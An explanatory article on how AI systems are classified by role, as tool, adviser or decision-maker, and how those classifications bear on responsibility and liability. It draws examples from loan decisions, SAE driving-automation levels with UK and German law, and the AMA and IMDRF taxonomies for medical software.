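# Classifying an AI System's Role in a Workflow to Allocate Responsibility

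## What it means to classify an AI system's role

Role classification means categorising an AI system by its part in a task relative to the humans involved. The usual categories range from tool to adviser to decision-maker. Legislators, standards bodies and companies use them for several purposes, of which allocating responsibility is the most disputed. The reasoning is that a person who takes a system's advice answers for the outcome, whereas somebody else does if the system made the decision. The best-known categories are the levels of driving automation, which set when a human driver may stop watching the road. Similar levels now exist for medical software and for AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out several steps towards a goal using software tools.

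### One loan, five arrangements

A bank's decision on a personal loan shows what such categories have to cover. The applicant, the clerk who handles the file, the bank, and the company that supplied the software all have a stake in it. In regulatory language, the software company is the provider, and the bank is the deployer because it uses the system in its own work.

In its smallest role, the software only retrieves the applicant's credit record and bank statements, and the clerk reads them and decides. The clerk can explain a refusal to the applicant because the reasons are the clerk's own. The bank is responsible for the clerk's work much as it was when the records came on paper. The software supplier has promised little more than to deliver the right records, so its main liability risk is a mix-up, such as adding someone else's missed payments to the applicant's file.

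Suppose the software also scores the applicant, using the records to estimate the chance of repayment. The clerk still decides, but now relies on a score without having seen how it was produced, and the supplier's choices about which facts count have begun to affect the result. The score also makes a refusal harder for the bank to explain. In the United States, Regulation B requires a lender to give the specific principal reasons for a refusal, and telling applicants that they missed a qualifying score is not enough. *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), a circular from the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, quotes that wording and adds that a lender cannot use a model's opacity as an excuse. The CFPB later withdrew the circular, which is listed in America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*,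 but the withdrawal did not change the regulation.

When the software recommends, the clerk receives an answer, "refuse", along with the number. The clerk may still approve the loan, but that now means going against a recommendation on file, and the clerk may have to defend the choice if the borrower defaults. Following the recommendation gives the clerk a ready excuse. The applicant probably notices no difference.

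When the software decides, the clerk passes on the refusal without making any judgement. Whether the bank or the supplier set the cut-off score beforehand matters for any question of fault. The boundary between this arrangement and the earlier ones can also blur, since the EU's highest court held in the SCHUFA case that a score can itself count as the decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

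Finally, the software may both decide on the application and pay out the loan. This makes no difference to a refused applicant, but it matters a good deal to the bank, because the money from a mistaken approval leaves before any employee has looked at the file. The European Union's consumer credit directive, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), then bars the lender from cancelling the agreement to the borrower's detriment because the lender did the creditworthiness check incorrectly, unless the borrower knowingly withheld or falsified information.

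Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026) similarly distinguish prediction, recommendation, decision and execution in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. The clerk's position changes at nearly every one of these steps, but one duty of a European bank stays the same once scoring has begun. Under Article 18 of the EU directive, an applicant can demand human intervention from the lender whenever the creditworthiness check involves automated processing of personal data. This includes a clear explanation, a chance to put the applicant's own view, and a review of both the assessment and the decision. The right applies whether a clerk weighs the score or the system refuses the application automatically. Member states have had to apply these rules since 20 November 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2023).

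### Kinds of responsibility

Suppose the software attached a stranger's missed payments to the file, then recommended refusal, and the clerk approved the recommendation. Asking "Who is responsible?" combines several questions, which *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates using a scheme adapted from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

Causal responsibility is the least demanding kind. It belongs to anything, including a machine, that helped bring about the outcome, and an outcome can have any number of causes. Porter and colleagues suggest a test from legal theory, under which a cause is a necessary element of some set of conditions that are together sufficient for the result. The faulty record-matching meets this test, as do the clerk's approval and, most likely, the bank's decision to install the software.

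Moral responsibility requires more than causing an outcome. According to Porter and colleagues, the actor must also have been able in practice to choose otherwise and have been in a position to foresee the consequences. A clerk who saw only the word "refuse", and not the records behind it, can fairly plead ignorance. To deserve blame, the actor must also have fallen short of a moral duty or an expected standard of care. Porter and colleagues rule out holding the software itself morally responsible because it cannot choose to act differently.

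Accountability is the duty to explain and answer for an outcome, whether or not one must also pay compensation for it. Writers disagree about how it relates to moral responsibility. Porter and colleagues treat it as the branch of moral responsibility concerned with deserving blame. The Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI, as summarised in *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), ties moral responsibility as a whole to who is answerable. Separating explanation from blame is useful in practice because the bank owes the applicant an explanation of the refusal even if every employee behaved impeccably.

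Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty. In the common-law tort of negligence, a claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm fell within the scope of the duty. A party that did nothing wrong can also be liable. An employer may have to pay for an employee's wrongs under vicarious liability, and *What's my role?* (2024) even allows for vicarious responsibility without any causal contribution.

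A role label does not directly allocate any of these. It assigns tasks and duties, which Porter and colleagues call role-responsibility. Here, the software has the task of recommending and the clerk has the duty of checking. People who write the labels usually assign duties in order to allocate accountability and liability. In a negligence claim, the label is relevant to the first element. If the bank's procedures require the clerk to check every refusal, they help establish what a careful clerk would have done, and a skipped check starts to look like a breach.

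The label does not change what caused an outcome, which is a matter of fact, and it cannot help the clerk foresee what the screen did not show. Porter and colleagues add that duties can be badly assigned. They ask that a duty be clearly stated, suited to its context, achievable with the support available, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. A clerk who must verify every refusal and also clear two hundred files a day has a duty that fails at least one of those criteria, probably two. Even a well-defined duty is necessary but not sufficient for liability. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) cites a framework by Franklin and colleagues in which role is one of nine factors, along with causality, knowledge, foreseeability, capability, intent, desire, autonomy and character.

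### Where the numbered scales come from

The practice of grading machines by number comes from engineering research on the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. When Sheridan and Verplank wrote *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), fully autonomous undersea robots did not exist, and the near-term plan was modest computer help for an operator who kept the planning and the decisions. Engineers therefore needed a way to describe how much the computer helped, so Sheridan and Verplank listed ten levels of automation. Each level is a numbered grade for how much of a task the machine performs instead of the human. The table below paraphrases the short form of the list that later researchers usually cite, with a loan refusal added as an illustration.

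| Level | What the computer does | In the loan office |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The clerk works alone |
| 2 | Lays out all the options | The screen lists every possible outcome |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | The screen shows two or three |
| 4 | Suggests one | The screen shows "refuse" |
| 5 | Acts on its suggestion if the human approves | The letter goes out when the clerk clicks |
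| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The letter goes out at five o'clock unless the clerk stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | The letter goes out and the clerk gets a notice |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only on request | The clerk can look the case up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if the program selects the case | The clerk hears of some refusals |
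| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the human | The clerk has no part in it |

The scale measures autonomy, the extent to which a system operates without human involvement, rather than competence. A crude rule that refuses everyone under 25 could be at level 10, and a very accurate model at level 4.

Two of the five loan arrangements don't fit naturally in the table. Fetching data and scoring an applicant both happen before there are any options to lay out, and the ten levels mostly cover choosing and acting. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), by Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, addresses this gap by splitting a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. It grades each function separately from low to high, so a system has a profile of four grades instead of a single number.

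The loan case shows why that matters. At one bank, the clerk collects the payslips, calls the employer, reads the credit record and enters the facts. The software applies the bank's lending rules and suggests "refuse", and the clerk agrees and writes the letter. At another bank, the software gathers the records, computes the score and suggests "refuse", and the clerk clicks to send the letter. Somebody grading only the choice would put the two systems at levels 4 and 5. But the first clerk has read the record and spoken to the employer, so the stranger's missed payments would probably come to light. The second clerk can also reject the suggestion, but is unlikely to have a reason to, because everything the clerk knows about the applicant came through the software.

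A profile describes a system better than a number does, but it still describes only the design. Both scales were designed to help engineers choose how much to automate, not to assign blame. Whether the grades also predict what people do at work is a separate question. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study human operators in complex systems, agree with an earlier critic that such models may not describe how these operators behave, and that the models' predictions can conflict with what observers see in real operations.

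### Stated role and actual role

Most disputes about role classification depend on the distinction between stated and actual roles. The stated role is the one a design document, label, contract or law gives to the system or the human. The actual role is the part the system or the human plays in determining the outcome when the system is used.

Mortgage lending provides an example of a stated role. Fannie Mae, the government-sponsored company that buys home loans from American lenders, supplies lenders with underwriting software called Desktop Underwriter. Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide* calls the software's output a "recommendation". If serious errors in a credit report have led to the result "Refer with Caution", or if extenuating circumstances explain a bad credit history, the lender may in many cases underwrite the loan by hand. The guide thus describes the software's role as advisory, with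 a human able to reconsider the result.

In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 workers in the United States for about 90 minutes each: six doctors, five people in banking, and five whose work involved software for scheduling, hiring or allocating resources. For each workplace, they asked who issued the decision that mattered, who could contest it, who had to explain it, and who bore the consequences when it went wrong. They found that AI played three roles.

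In the hospitals and clinics, the AI system was an *assistant*. It flagged anomalies or suggested diagnoses, and the doctors made the final decision and had to answer for it. In the banks it was an *arbiter*. It approved or refused loans, and the staff had to explain its decisions. One banker said of refused customers, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." Two others thought the software had missed the context of bankruptcies that followed medical-insurance problems or natural disasters, and said they had few ways to register an exception. Those cases sound much like the extenuating circumstances for which Fannie Mae allows manual underwriting. The comparison is loose, because the study lists the bankers' software only as an automated underwriting system, and an option in a lender's manual may never be available to a branch employee. Still, one of the bankers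 complained of a system that returns "no" and "refer with caution".

In the third group of workplaces, AI acted as a *manager*, meaning that its output set the expected course of action. Some of these systems assigned shifts and stations. Two others, used in recruiting and marketing, only made recommendations, as the doctors' software did. Lee and colleagues still classed them as managers because staff had to justify departing from a recommendation, whereas overriding the software was an ordinary part of the doctors' job. "If you disagree, you have to explain yourself to the team," the recruiting director said. Two products with the same stated role can therefore have different actual roles, and the difference may depend entirely on how each workplace expects staff to treat the output.

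Lee and colleagues call the bankers' situation accountability-authority asymmetry, meaning that workers remain accountable for outcomes after the authority to decide them has moved to the software. Their evidence shows that this happens in some workplaces, but not how often. The sample is small, and each role corresponds to one line of work, so the study cannot separate the effect of the arbiter role from the effect of working in a bank. It also relies on interviews with workers and demonstrations of their software, and does not count how often anyone overrode the software.

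### Three views of who should answer

When an AI system's stated and actual roles match, it hardly matters which one is used to assign legal responsibility. The hard case is when bank policy describes a refusal as the clerk's decision, but the clerk approved the system's recommendation in four seconds, as with nearly every other recommendation that day. There are three main views on how to treat this case.

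One view is that responsibility should follow the assigned role. The policy made the software an adviser and the clerk the decision-maker, so the clerk answers for the refusal, and so does the bank as the clerk's employer. If the policy had given the decision to the software, the question would be how far the bank and the supplier are each responsible. This view is appealing because everyone knows who is responsible early enough to train staff, buy insurance and negotiate the contract.

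Another view is that responsibility should depend on the stakes and on how much the system actually influences the decision. On this view, if the clerk approves whatever appears on the screen, the software is making the decision, and the bank and supplier should have the duties that apply to automated decisions. Those duties should be heavier for a mortgage than for a small overdraft. This approach requires someone to measure the system's influence, which is harder than reading a policy.

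The remaining view is that responsibility stays with people and organisations whatever role the software has. Porter and colleagues hold that liability and moral responsibility must trace back to the individuals and institutions involved over a system's life, or no one will be responsible. On this view, a role label can help to divide the work among clerk, bank and supplier, but no label can shift blame onto the software.

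## Driving: responsibility that changes hands at a set level

Driving is the best case for the view that responsibility should follow the assigned role. The task is narrow enough for engineers to write down who does which part of it, and the machine takes over at a definite moment, which the car can record. A person who switches on a feature that allows them to read a book has clearly stopped driving, whereas it is hard to say whether a bank clerk who approves a recommendation in four seconds has decided anything. It would be unfair to prosecute the person in the car for not seeing a stationary lorry. The company that built the feature chose where it would work and, unlike that person, can correct a fault in every other car of the same model.

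For responsibility to change hands at a set level, everyone has to know when a person may stop watching the road. The usual reference is a six-level scale from SAE International, an association of engineers.

### What decides the level

The scale appears in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016. For the first edition, published in 2014, SAE's committee largely adopted the levels in a study by BASt, Germany's federal highway research institute, on the legal consequences of vehicle automation, and added a level for full automation. The 2021 edition is still current, although its ISO counterpart, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), is due for revision.

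J3016 starts from the *dynamic driving task*, which is everything a driver does from moment to moment in traffic. It includes steering, controlling speed, watching for and responding to hazards, planning manoeuvres and signalling. It excludes choosing the destination and departure time.

A feature that continuously handles either steering or speed is at Level 1, and one that handles both together is at Level 2. Automatic emergency braking doesn't qualify for either level, because it acts only for a moment and leaves the driver's job unchanged.

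Level 2 and Level 3 differ in who watches the road. A Level 2 feature can recognise only some hazards, so the driver has to watch all the time. At Level 3 the system does all the watching and responding, so it performs the whole dynamic driving task.

Level 3 and Level 4 differ in who takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its design. J3016 calls this takeover the *fallback*. At Level 3, a person takes over, the "fallback-ready user", who need not supervise but must respond to a request to intervene. A Level 4 system must bring the car to a stable stop on its own, for example on the hard shoulder with its hazard lights on.

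Every feature from Level 1 to Level 4 has an *operational design domain*, the conditions the manufacturer designed it for. These may include types of road, speeds, weather, daylight or a particular part of a city. A Level 5 feature has no such limits and can drive wherever a typically skilled human reasonably could.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Conditions |
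|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver does one, system the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | Person, on request | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The level applies to the feature that is running, not to the car. One car could have Level 1 cruise control, a Level 2 motorway assistant, a Level 3 feature for traffic jams and Level 4 valet parking, so the person's role may change several times in a single trip.

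The person also does not have to be in the car. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, gives an example in a 2021 interview about the new edition, SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation*. A driverless car meets a double-parked vehicle and can only pass by crossing into the oncoming lane, so it signals an operations centre. If somebody there steers it past with a joystick, the car is at Level 3. If that person only sends instructions and the system does the driving, it is at Level 4.

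A feature's level expresses what the manufacturer designed the feature to do, so no test can establish it. SAE International describes levels as "assigned, rather than measured". Someone who falls asleep while using a Level 3 feature is still the fallback-ready user, and a prototype designed for Level 4 remains at Level 4 even while a test driver constantly supervises it. J3016 therefore classifies stated roles, and it defines "role" as what each party is expected to do under the design, whether or not they do it. It also describes its levels as technical rather than legal, so a legislature still has to attach duties to them.

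### One motorway journey at three levels

Suppose three commuters take the same motorway to work in cars that look alike. One car has a Level 2 feature, one a Level 3 feature and one a Level 4 feature, all designed for motorways.

Each commuter drives to the motorway manually and decides there whether to switch the feature on. Once it is on, the Level 2 commuter is still the driver, the Level 3 commuter becomes the fallback-ready user, and the Level 4 commuter becomes a passenger, despite sitting behind the wheel.

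In steady traffic, Level 2, 3 and 4 cars all keep their lane and their distance. The Level 2 driver must watch the road throughout, even if the design allows hands off the wheel. The Level 3 user can look away but must stay able to notice and act on a request to take over, while the Level 4 passenger can sleep.

Then a ladder falls off a lorry. The Level 2 driver has to brake or steer round it, possibly without any warning from the car. In the other two cars the system has to deal with the ladder, because there is no time to hand control to anybody.

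A few kilometres later, police are directing traffic around a crash, a situation none of the features can handle. The Level 2 driver takes the wheel. The Level 3 system issues a request to intervene and keeps driving for at least several seconds while its user gets ready to take over. The Level 4 system may prompt its passenger to drive, but if the passenger stays asleep, it has to stop the car safely by itself.

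Suppose a radar sensor fails on a bridge with no hard shoulder. The Level 2 driver takes over at once. The Level 3 system requests that its user take over. It might have pulled over without help on another stretch of road, but its designers classed it as Level 3 because they cannot guarantee that it can do so everywhere. The Level 4 system must reach a safe stop even on the bridge, in its own lane if necessary. Under J3016, the Level 3 user is also expected to react to a fault that anyone in the car would feel, such as broken suspension, even without a request from the system.

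At the exit, the Level 2 driver leaves the motorway as usual. The Level 3 user has to respond to one more request. If the user doesn't respond, the car may stop in its lane with the hazard lights on, but J3016 does not require it to. The Level 4 passenger gets an alert and can safely ignore it, but will then be late for work.

### How British law turns roles into liability

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) allocates responsibility by role without using SAE's numbers. Under the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously if its equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately. This boundary is roughly the same as J3016's between Levels 2 and 3. The important difference is that, beyond the manufacturer's design intent, the Act requires the government to be satisfied that the car can drive itself safely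 and legally in specified places and circumstances. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the safety principles for that judgement, proposes that self-driving cars should match a careful and competent human driver, a standard the department considers higher than the average driver's.

Every authorised vehicle must have an *authorised self-driving entity*, which has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass the test. The entity must be of good repute and financially sound. If the car breaks a traffic rule while driving itself, the breach is a regulatory matter for the entity rather than an offence that puts points on a driver's licence. The government can suspend or withdraw the car's authorisation, and the Act also provides for fines and orders to put things right.

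The person in the driver's seat is the *user-in-charge* if a feature authorised for use with a user-in-charge is on and they could take control but are not doing so. A user-in-charge commits no offence arising from the way the car drives. They keep this immunity after the role ends if the car makes a dangerous manoeuvre and the result follows just after they take the wheel, unless their own driving was below the standard of a careful and competent driver.

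A user-in-charge still counts as the driver for purposes outside the immunity. The Act excludes a driver's condition and qualifications from the protection, so being drunk or unlicensed remains an offence. The immunity also doesn't cover unpaid tolls or a car that the user has left parked illegally, and it doesn't protect someone who tampers with the equipment so that the feature runs where it is not authorised. The Act creates a new offence of switching the feature on when the car is in an obviously dangerous state. Anyone who relies on the immunity in court has to prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time, so the car's records are valuable evidence.

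The Act allows the government to license *no-user-in-charge operators* for vehicles that have nobody in a position to drive. These operators have general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during a journey. Using a vehicle on the road with neither a driver nor such an operator is punishable by up to two years in prison, or up to life if it kills someone.

All of this concerns criminal and regulatory liability, while compensation falls under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. When an insured car causes a crash while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim, who doesn't have to argue about the software. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, which may be the manufacturer. Slaughter and May's *Shaping the future of automated vehicles* adds that self-driving entities and no-user-in-charge operators will need business insurance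 as well as motor cover.

As of late 2026, most of the 2024 Act is not yet in operation. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026), permits for automated passenger services became available on 15 May 2026, but much of the rest still needs secondary legislation. The government cannot authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament have approved the safety principles, and the consultation on them closed only in September. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* gives the second half of 2027 as the expected date for full implementation, including authorisation. Nobody can be a user-in-charge until vehicles are authorised, so no court has had to apply the immunity.

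Passenger services may arrive sooner through the permits and a separate pilot scheme. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) reported in October that several American and Chinese cities had fully driverless services but Europe had none. London could be the first European city with one, but the government needs the consent of Transport for London, the city's transport authority, before issuing a permit there.

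### German law and the Mercedes commitment

Germany acted earlier and shifted less responsibility away from the driver. Under a 2017 amendment to its Road Traffic Act, a person who switches on an automated driving function is still legally the driver. They may turn their attention away from the traffic, but must stay alert enough to take over without delay when the system requests it or when obvious circumstances show that the function can no longer be used as intended. The system must make its request in good time. In an interview with SAE International, Wendling says German law already reflects the principle that a system cannot hand over an emergency and must first get through any situation in which seconds matter.

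In Germany, the vehicle's keeper, usually its owner, is liable to the victim regardless of fault. The driver is also liable unless they can show they were not at fault. A driver who was using a Level 3 feature properly has a good chance of showing this, but the keeper remains liable and the keeper's insurer pays. A further amendment in 2021 allowed driverless vehicles in approved operating areas, under a human technical supervisor who can deactivate them remotely.

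Mercedes-Benz began selling a Level 3 feature, Drive Pilot, to German customers in 2022. At first it worked only on motorways, at up to 60 km/h. Mercedes accepted responsibility as the manufacturer if the system failed while the customer was using it properly, which is close to what product-liability law would have required anyway. It did not offer to cover a driver who ignored a takeover request, although many readers took press reports that year to mean that Mercedes would pay for any crash while Drive Pilot was on. The commitment also could not remove the keeper's liability to the victim, which is set by statute. It still mattered commercially, because customers are unlikely to pay for a feature that lets them look away from the road if the manufacturer will blame them for doing so.

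### The boundary between Levels 2 and 3

A driver may find it very hard to tell a good Level 2 feature from a Level 3 one. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) notes that some Level 2 systems now let drivers take their hands off the wheel, and that such systems may change lanes without a prompt from the driver. Some suppliers sell them as "L2+", which suggests that they are almost Level 3. Legally they are still far from it, because the driver remains responsible for watching everything.

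Wendling rejects a middle ground. In SAE International's interview, she says that a car which does all the driving "except sometimes it screws up" needs a driver who pays attention, so it is not an automated driving system. J3016 rules out fractional levels such as 2.5 for much the same reason. For allocating duties, this is surely right, because nobody can half-watch a road and a court has to know whether the person had a duty to watch it.

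The weak point is that the manufacturer chooses whether to call its feature Level 2 or Level 3. Wendling expects liability and alert competitors to deter companies from selling a Level 2 feature as Level 3. But neither deters a company from calling a feature Level 2 when it can handle almost everything, which leaves the driver responsible for the rare hazard it misses. The British Act doesn't prevent this, since the immunity depends on authorisation and a company can choose not to apply. The fatal crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 feature, and Uber's test car brought the problem of the supervising human into the courts.

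### The takeover request

At Level 3, the person may have been doing something else for half an hour when the request to take over comes. They have to look up, work out where the other cars are and decide what to do. J3016 allows for "at least several seconds", which may not be enough.

The British government has not settled the rules for handing control back to a person. The Department for Transport's call for evidence, *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, has a section on users-in-charge and requests that they resume control. According to Shoosmiths' *The UK's roadmap for getting automated vehicles on the road*, the government wants to know how quickly and safely people can do this, what they should be allowed to do in the meantime, and whether they need training or a test. The draft safety principles do not cover the handover, which the Department for Transport leaves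 to other parts of the framework.

The reply from supporters of Level 3 is that good rules can put most of the risk of a bad handover on the vehicle. Wendling's principle that a system must not hand over an emergency is one such rule. UK Parliament went further for cars that issue what the Act calls a "transition demand". The government has to set requirements designed to ensure, as far as reasonably practicable, that:

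- any lawful user can perceive the demand, including users with disabilities;
- the user has enough time to prepare and take control;
- the car continues to drive safely and legally during that time;
- a second signal marks the end of the period;
- the car copes safely if nobody takes over.

The immunity ends when the period ends, whether or not the person has touched the wheel. The person remains immune, however, if the offence results from the car's failure to deal safely with the lack of a response. A user who sleeps through the demand can therefore be prosecuted for what happens next, but not for a dangerous stop that the system should have performed better.

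The British Act's division of responsibility is fair on paper, and it is clearer than J3016 and German law in one respect: its immunity has no exception for problems the person should notice without a request. Under the other two, the person is expected to notice certain problems unprompted, which is odd for someone who is allowed to look away and invites legal disputes after crashes. But none of this shows that people can take over in the time available, and if they can't, the fault lies with the role rather than the person in it.

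### Numbers read as a ranking

SAE International describes the levels as "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that they name different arrangements without ranking them. A higher level is not necessarily more advanced. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have operated at Level 4 for decades, but building a Level 3 car that can handle mixed traffic and bad weather is a far harder technical problem. A higher level also does not necessarily mean fewer crashes.

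Few people read the scale that way. Kim and colleagues found that people still use it as a ranking in practice, and they cite earlier criticism by Stayton and Stilgoe that it presents automation as a straight line on which more is better. SAE's defence is correct about the definitions but rather weak on the numbering. Numbering six categories from 0 to 5 invites readers to rank them, and J3016 itself describes its categories as providing a "step-wise progression". The misreading is harmful for responsibility because a buyer who sees Level 2 as two-fifths of the way to full automation may watch the road correspondingly less, even though the driver's duty to watch has not shrunk at all.

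### What drivers think they have bought

In a 2021 survey by Harms and colleagues, 92% of European consumers believed that they could already buy a self-driving car from a wide variety of brands, although no car with a Level 3 system had yet reached the European market. Kim and colleagues, a group that includes Harms, cite this figure and also report that names containing "auto" make drivers feel less responsible for driving safely than names containing "assist".

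Wendling answers that J3016 is an engineering standard and "not really aimed at the general public", for whom SAE produced a simplified chart. Kim and colleagues accept that the standard is for experts, but argue that its real audience is much larger because journalists and car dealers also use the levels. Owners may not find the levels in their manuals, where they need them most. The manuals the team examined for Level 2 systems, including Tesla's Autopilot, Ford's BlueCruise and Cadillac's Super Cruise, gave each system's brand name but not its level.

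Their own evidence is thin. It comes from one three-hour workshop at a 2023 conference, with seven experts from universities, public bodies and the car industry in four European countries, plus desk research into media coverage, existing classifications and owners' manuals. The experts split into groups to represent drivers, manufacturers and policymakers, so the "driver perspective" came from specialists imagining what drivers need. The workshop is a useful source of criticisms, but it cannot show how common any misunderstanding is. The 92% figure shows that people were badly wrong about what was on sale, but not that the SAE levels misled them. Advertising seems at least as likely a cause.

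From 7 January 2027, British law will allow companies marketing to UK consumers to use terms such as "self-driving", "driverless" and "autonomous driving" only for vehicles that the government has listed or authorised as able to drive themselves (Simmons & Simmons). A separate provision of the Act makes it an offence to use other words to give the false impression that a vehicle can drive itself. SAE's committee instead advised engineers to avoid "self-driving" and "autonomous" altogether, because people use them inconsistently. The new rules apply to marketing, so they probably won't affect headlines such as *2027 will be the UK's year of the self-driving car* (McNamara, 2026), from an Auto Express article whose summary is about the market for "L2++" cars.

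### Three modes instead of six levels

Several organisations have tried to replace the numbered levels with names that make clear what drivers must do. Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, distinguishes *assisted*, *automated* and *autonomous* driving. BASt, whose earlier work gave SAE most of its levels, adopted the same three modes in 2021 to communicate with the public. In assisted mode the driver keeps full responsibility. In automated mode the vehicle drives, but the person must resume driving when the system requests it. In autonomous mode no driver has to intervene. Kim and colleagues describe the automated mode as giving full responsibility to the vehicle, but in law that responsibility has to go to somebody who can pay a fine or lose a licence, such as Britain's authorised self-driving entity.

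MEDIATOR, a research project on driving automation, also proposed three modes but divided them differently, with manual driving at Level 0, assisted driving at Levels 1 and 2, and a single mode for Levels 3 and 4. This division is simple, but the BASt version is clearly better for allocating responsibility because MEDIATOR's third mode groups drivers who must respond to a takeover request with drivers who can sleep through one.

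Three modes still don't show where a feature works, and a driver who knows that the car is in automated mode also needs to know that the mode ends at the next junction. Kim and colleagues suggest replacing the single SAE number with two descriptions, one of what the system can do and where, and one of what the human must do. They concede that designing a clearly better scheme is hard. The British Act already requires something similar. Each feature's authorisation must state whether the feature needs a user-in-charge, how to switch it on and off, and the locations and circumstances in which the car can drive itself.

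## Medicine: assistive, augmentative and autonomous systems

A car can record the moment when its driver may stop watching the road, but medicine rarely has an equivalent. Most medical software gives its output to a doctor, who also considers an examination, other tests and the patient's history, so it can be hard to tell afterwards how much the software influenced the decision. American billing codes classify software by the work it does for the doctor, while international regulators also consider how ill the patient is.

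### Three categories for billing

The American Medical Association (AMA) publishes Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), the codes that doctors in the United States use to bill insurers. Appendix S of CPT classifies medical AI as assistive, augmentative or autonomous. When the AMA's editorial panel first considered this taxonomy in 2021, only one code covered an AI service. The panel has since accepted 43, according to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*. In May 2026, the panel revised the definitions because applicants wanted clearer boundaries, especially between assistive and augmentative.

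The AMA's current *CPT Appendix S* classifies software by its output and by the role that output plays in a patient's care. Software is *assistive* if it presents clinically relevant data without deriving a score, index or classification, or drawing a conclusion. A doctor or other qualified professional has to interpret the output and write the report. A program that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram for a radiologist to examine would fit this description.

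*Augmentative* software derives a measure that differs in kind from the data it received, so averaging a patient's blood pressure readings does not count. The previous edition of the AMA's *Appendix S* (2025) gives the example of estimating coronary fractional flow reserve, which shows how much a narrowed artery restricts the blood supply to the heart. Cardiologists traditionally measure this by threading a wire into the artery, but the software can estimate it from a scan. The AMA wants makers to validate such a measure against one already in clinical use or, if there isn't one, to show that it affects how doctors manage patients.

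*Autonomous* software derives its own measures and also interprets them, without a doctor's involvement at the time. The 2025 edition gives retinal imaging under code 92229 as its example. There are three levels of autonomous software, which a program for adjusting insulin doses can illustrate:

- At Level I, the program recommends a new dose, and the doctor decides whether to order it.
- At Level II, the program alerts the doctor that it will change the dose at noon, which leaves a reasonable opportunity to cancel.
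- At Level III, the program changes the dose itself and carries on unless the doctor intervenes. The doctor reviews the patient's blood sugar over several changes to see whether the treatment is working.

"Autonomous" therefore implies less independence in the AMA's classification than it does in driving. The AMA uses "automatically" only to describe how the algorithm gets from input to output, so a Level I program is autonomous even though a doctor must act before anything happens to the patient. On Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale, Level I would be at about level 4 or 5, and Level II matches level 6, at which the human has a limited time to veto the action.

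The line between assistive and augmentative is still hard to draw. The AMA treats a risk score as augmentative, but it also allows assistive software to describe a finding as "suggestive of" or a "risk for" a condition. A program that displays "raised risk" could therefore be assistive and one that displays "risk 0.8" augmentative, even though both do the same calculation.

Appendix S does not allocate liability. The blog Discoveries in Health Policy (2026) complained in January that the AMA had never explained what the taxonomy was for. According to the revised text, it helps applicants word the descriptions of billing codes. The AMA also expects doctors to use it to judge how much oversight a program needs, and insurers to use it to decide what to pay for. The taxonomy could still matter in a negligence claim, as the bank's checking procedures could, because it requires a doctor to interpret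 assistive output.

### How ill the patient is

The AMA's three categories do not account for the stakes, so an autonomous program for acne and one for strokes belong in the same category. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, addressed this in a 2014 framework that classifies programs by both the role of their output and the seriousness of the patient's situation.

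In the IMDRF's terms, software *informs* clinical management if it gathers information or presents options. It *drives* clinical management if it aids a diagnosis or guides the next test or treatment. It *treats or diagnoses* if someone will act on its output immediately or soon. A critical situation is life-threatening or calls for major or urgent treatment, while a serious one usually allows more time. The categories run from I (lowest impact on patients and public health) to IV (highest).

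| Role of the output | Critical situation | Serious situation | Non-serious situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats or diagnoses | IV | III: IDx-DR | II |
| Drives clinical management | III | II: coronary flow estimate | I |
| Informs clinical management | II | I | I |

Of the two products in the table, IDx-DR examines retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease, which can cause blindness but seldom needs treatment the same day. It produces a result without a specialist, so it belongs in category III. The coronary flow estimate helps a cardiologist decide whether to investigate the artery further in a patient with stable chest pain, so it belongs in category II. Both placements are debatable. For example, the IMDRF lists screening under "treats or diagnoses" but identifying early signs of disease under "drives", and IDx-DR arguably does both.

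A program that only informs a doctor in a critical situation falls in the same category as one that diagnoses a non-serious condition. The grid is therefore a fairly good starting point for anyone who thinks responsibility should depend on a program's influence and the stakes. But regulators designed it to help decide how closely to scrutinise a product, and it does not identify who should compensate a patient.

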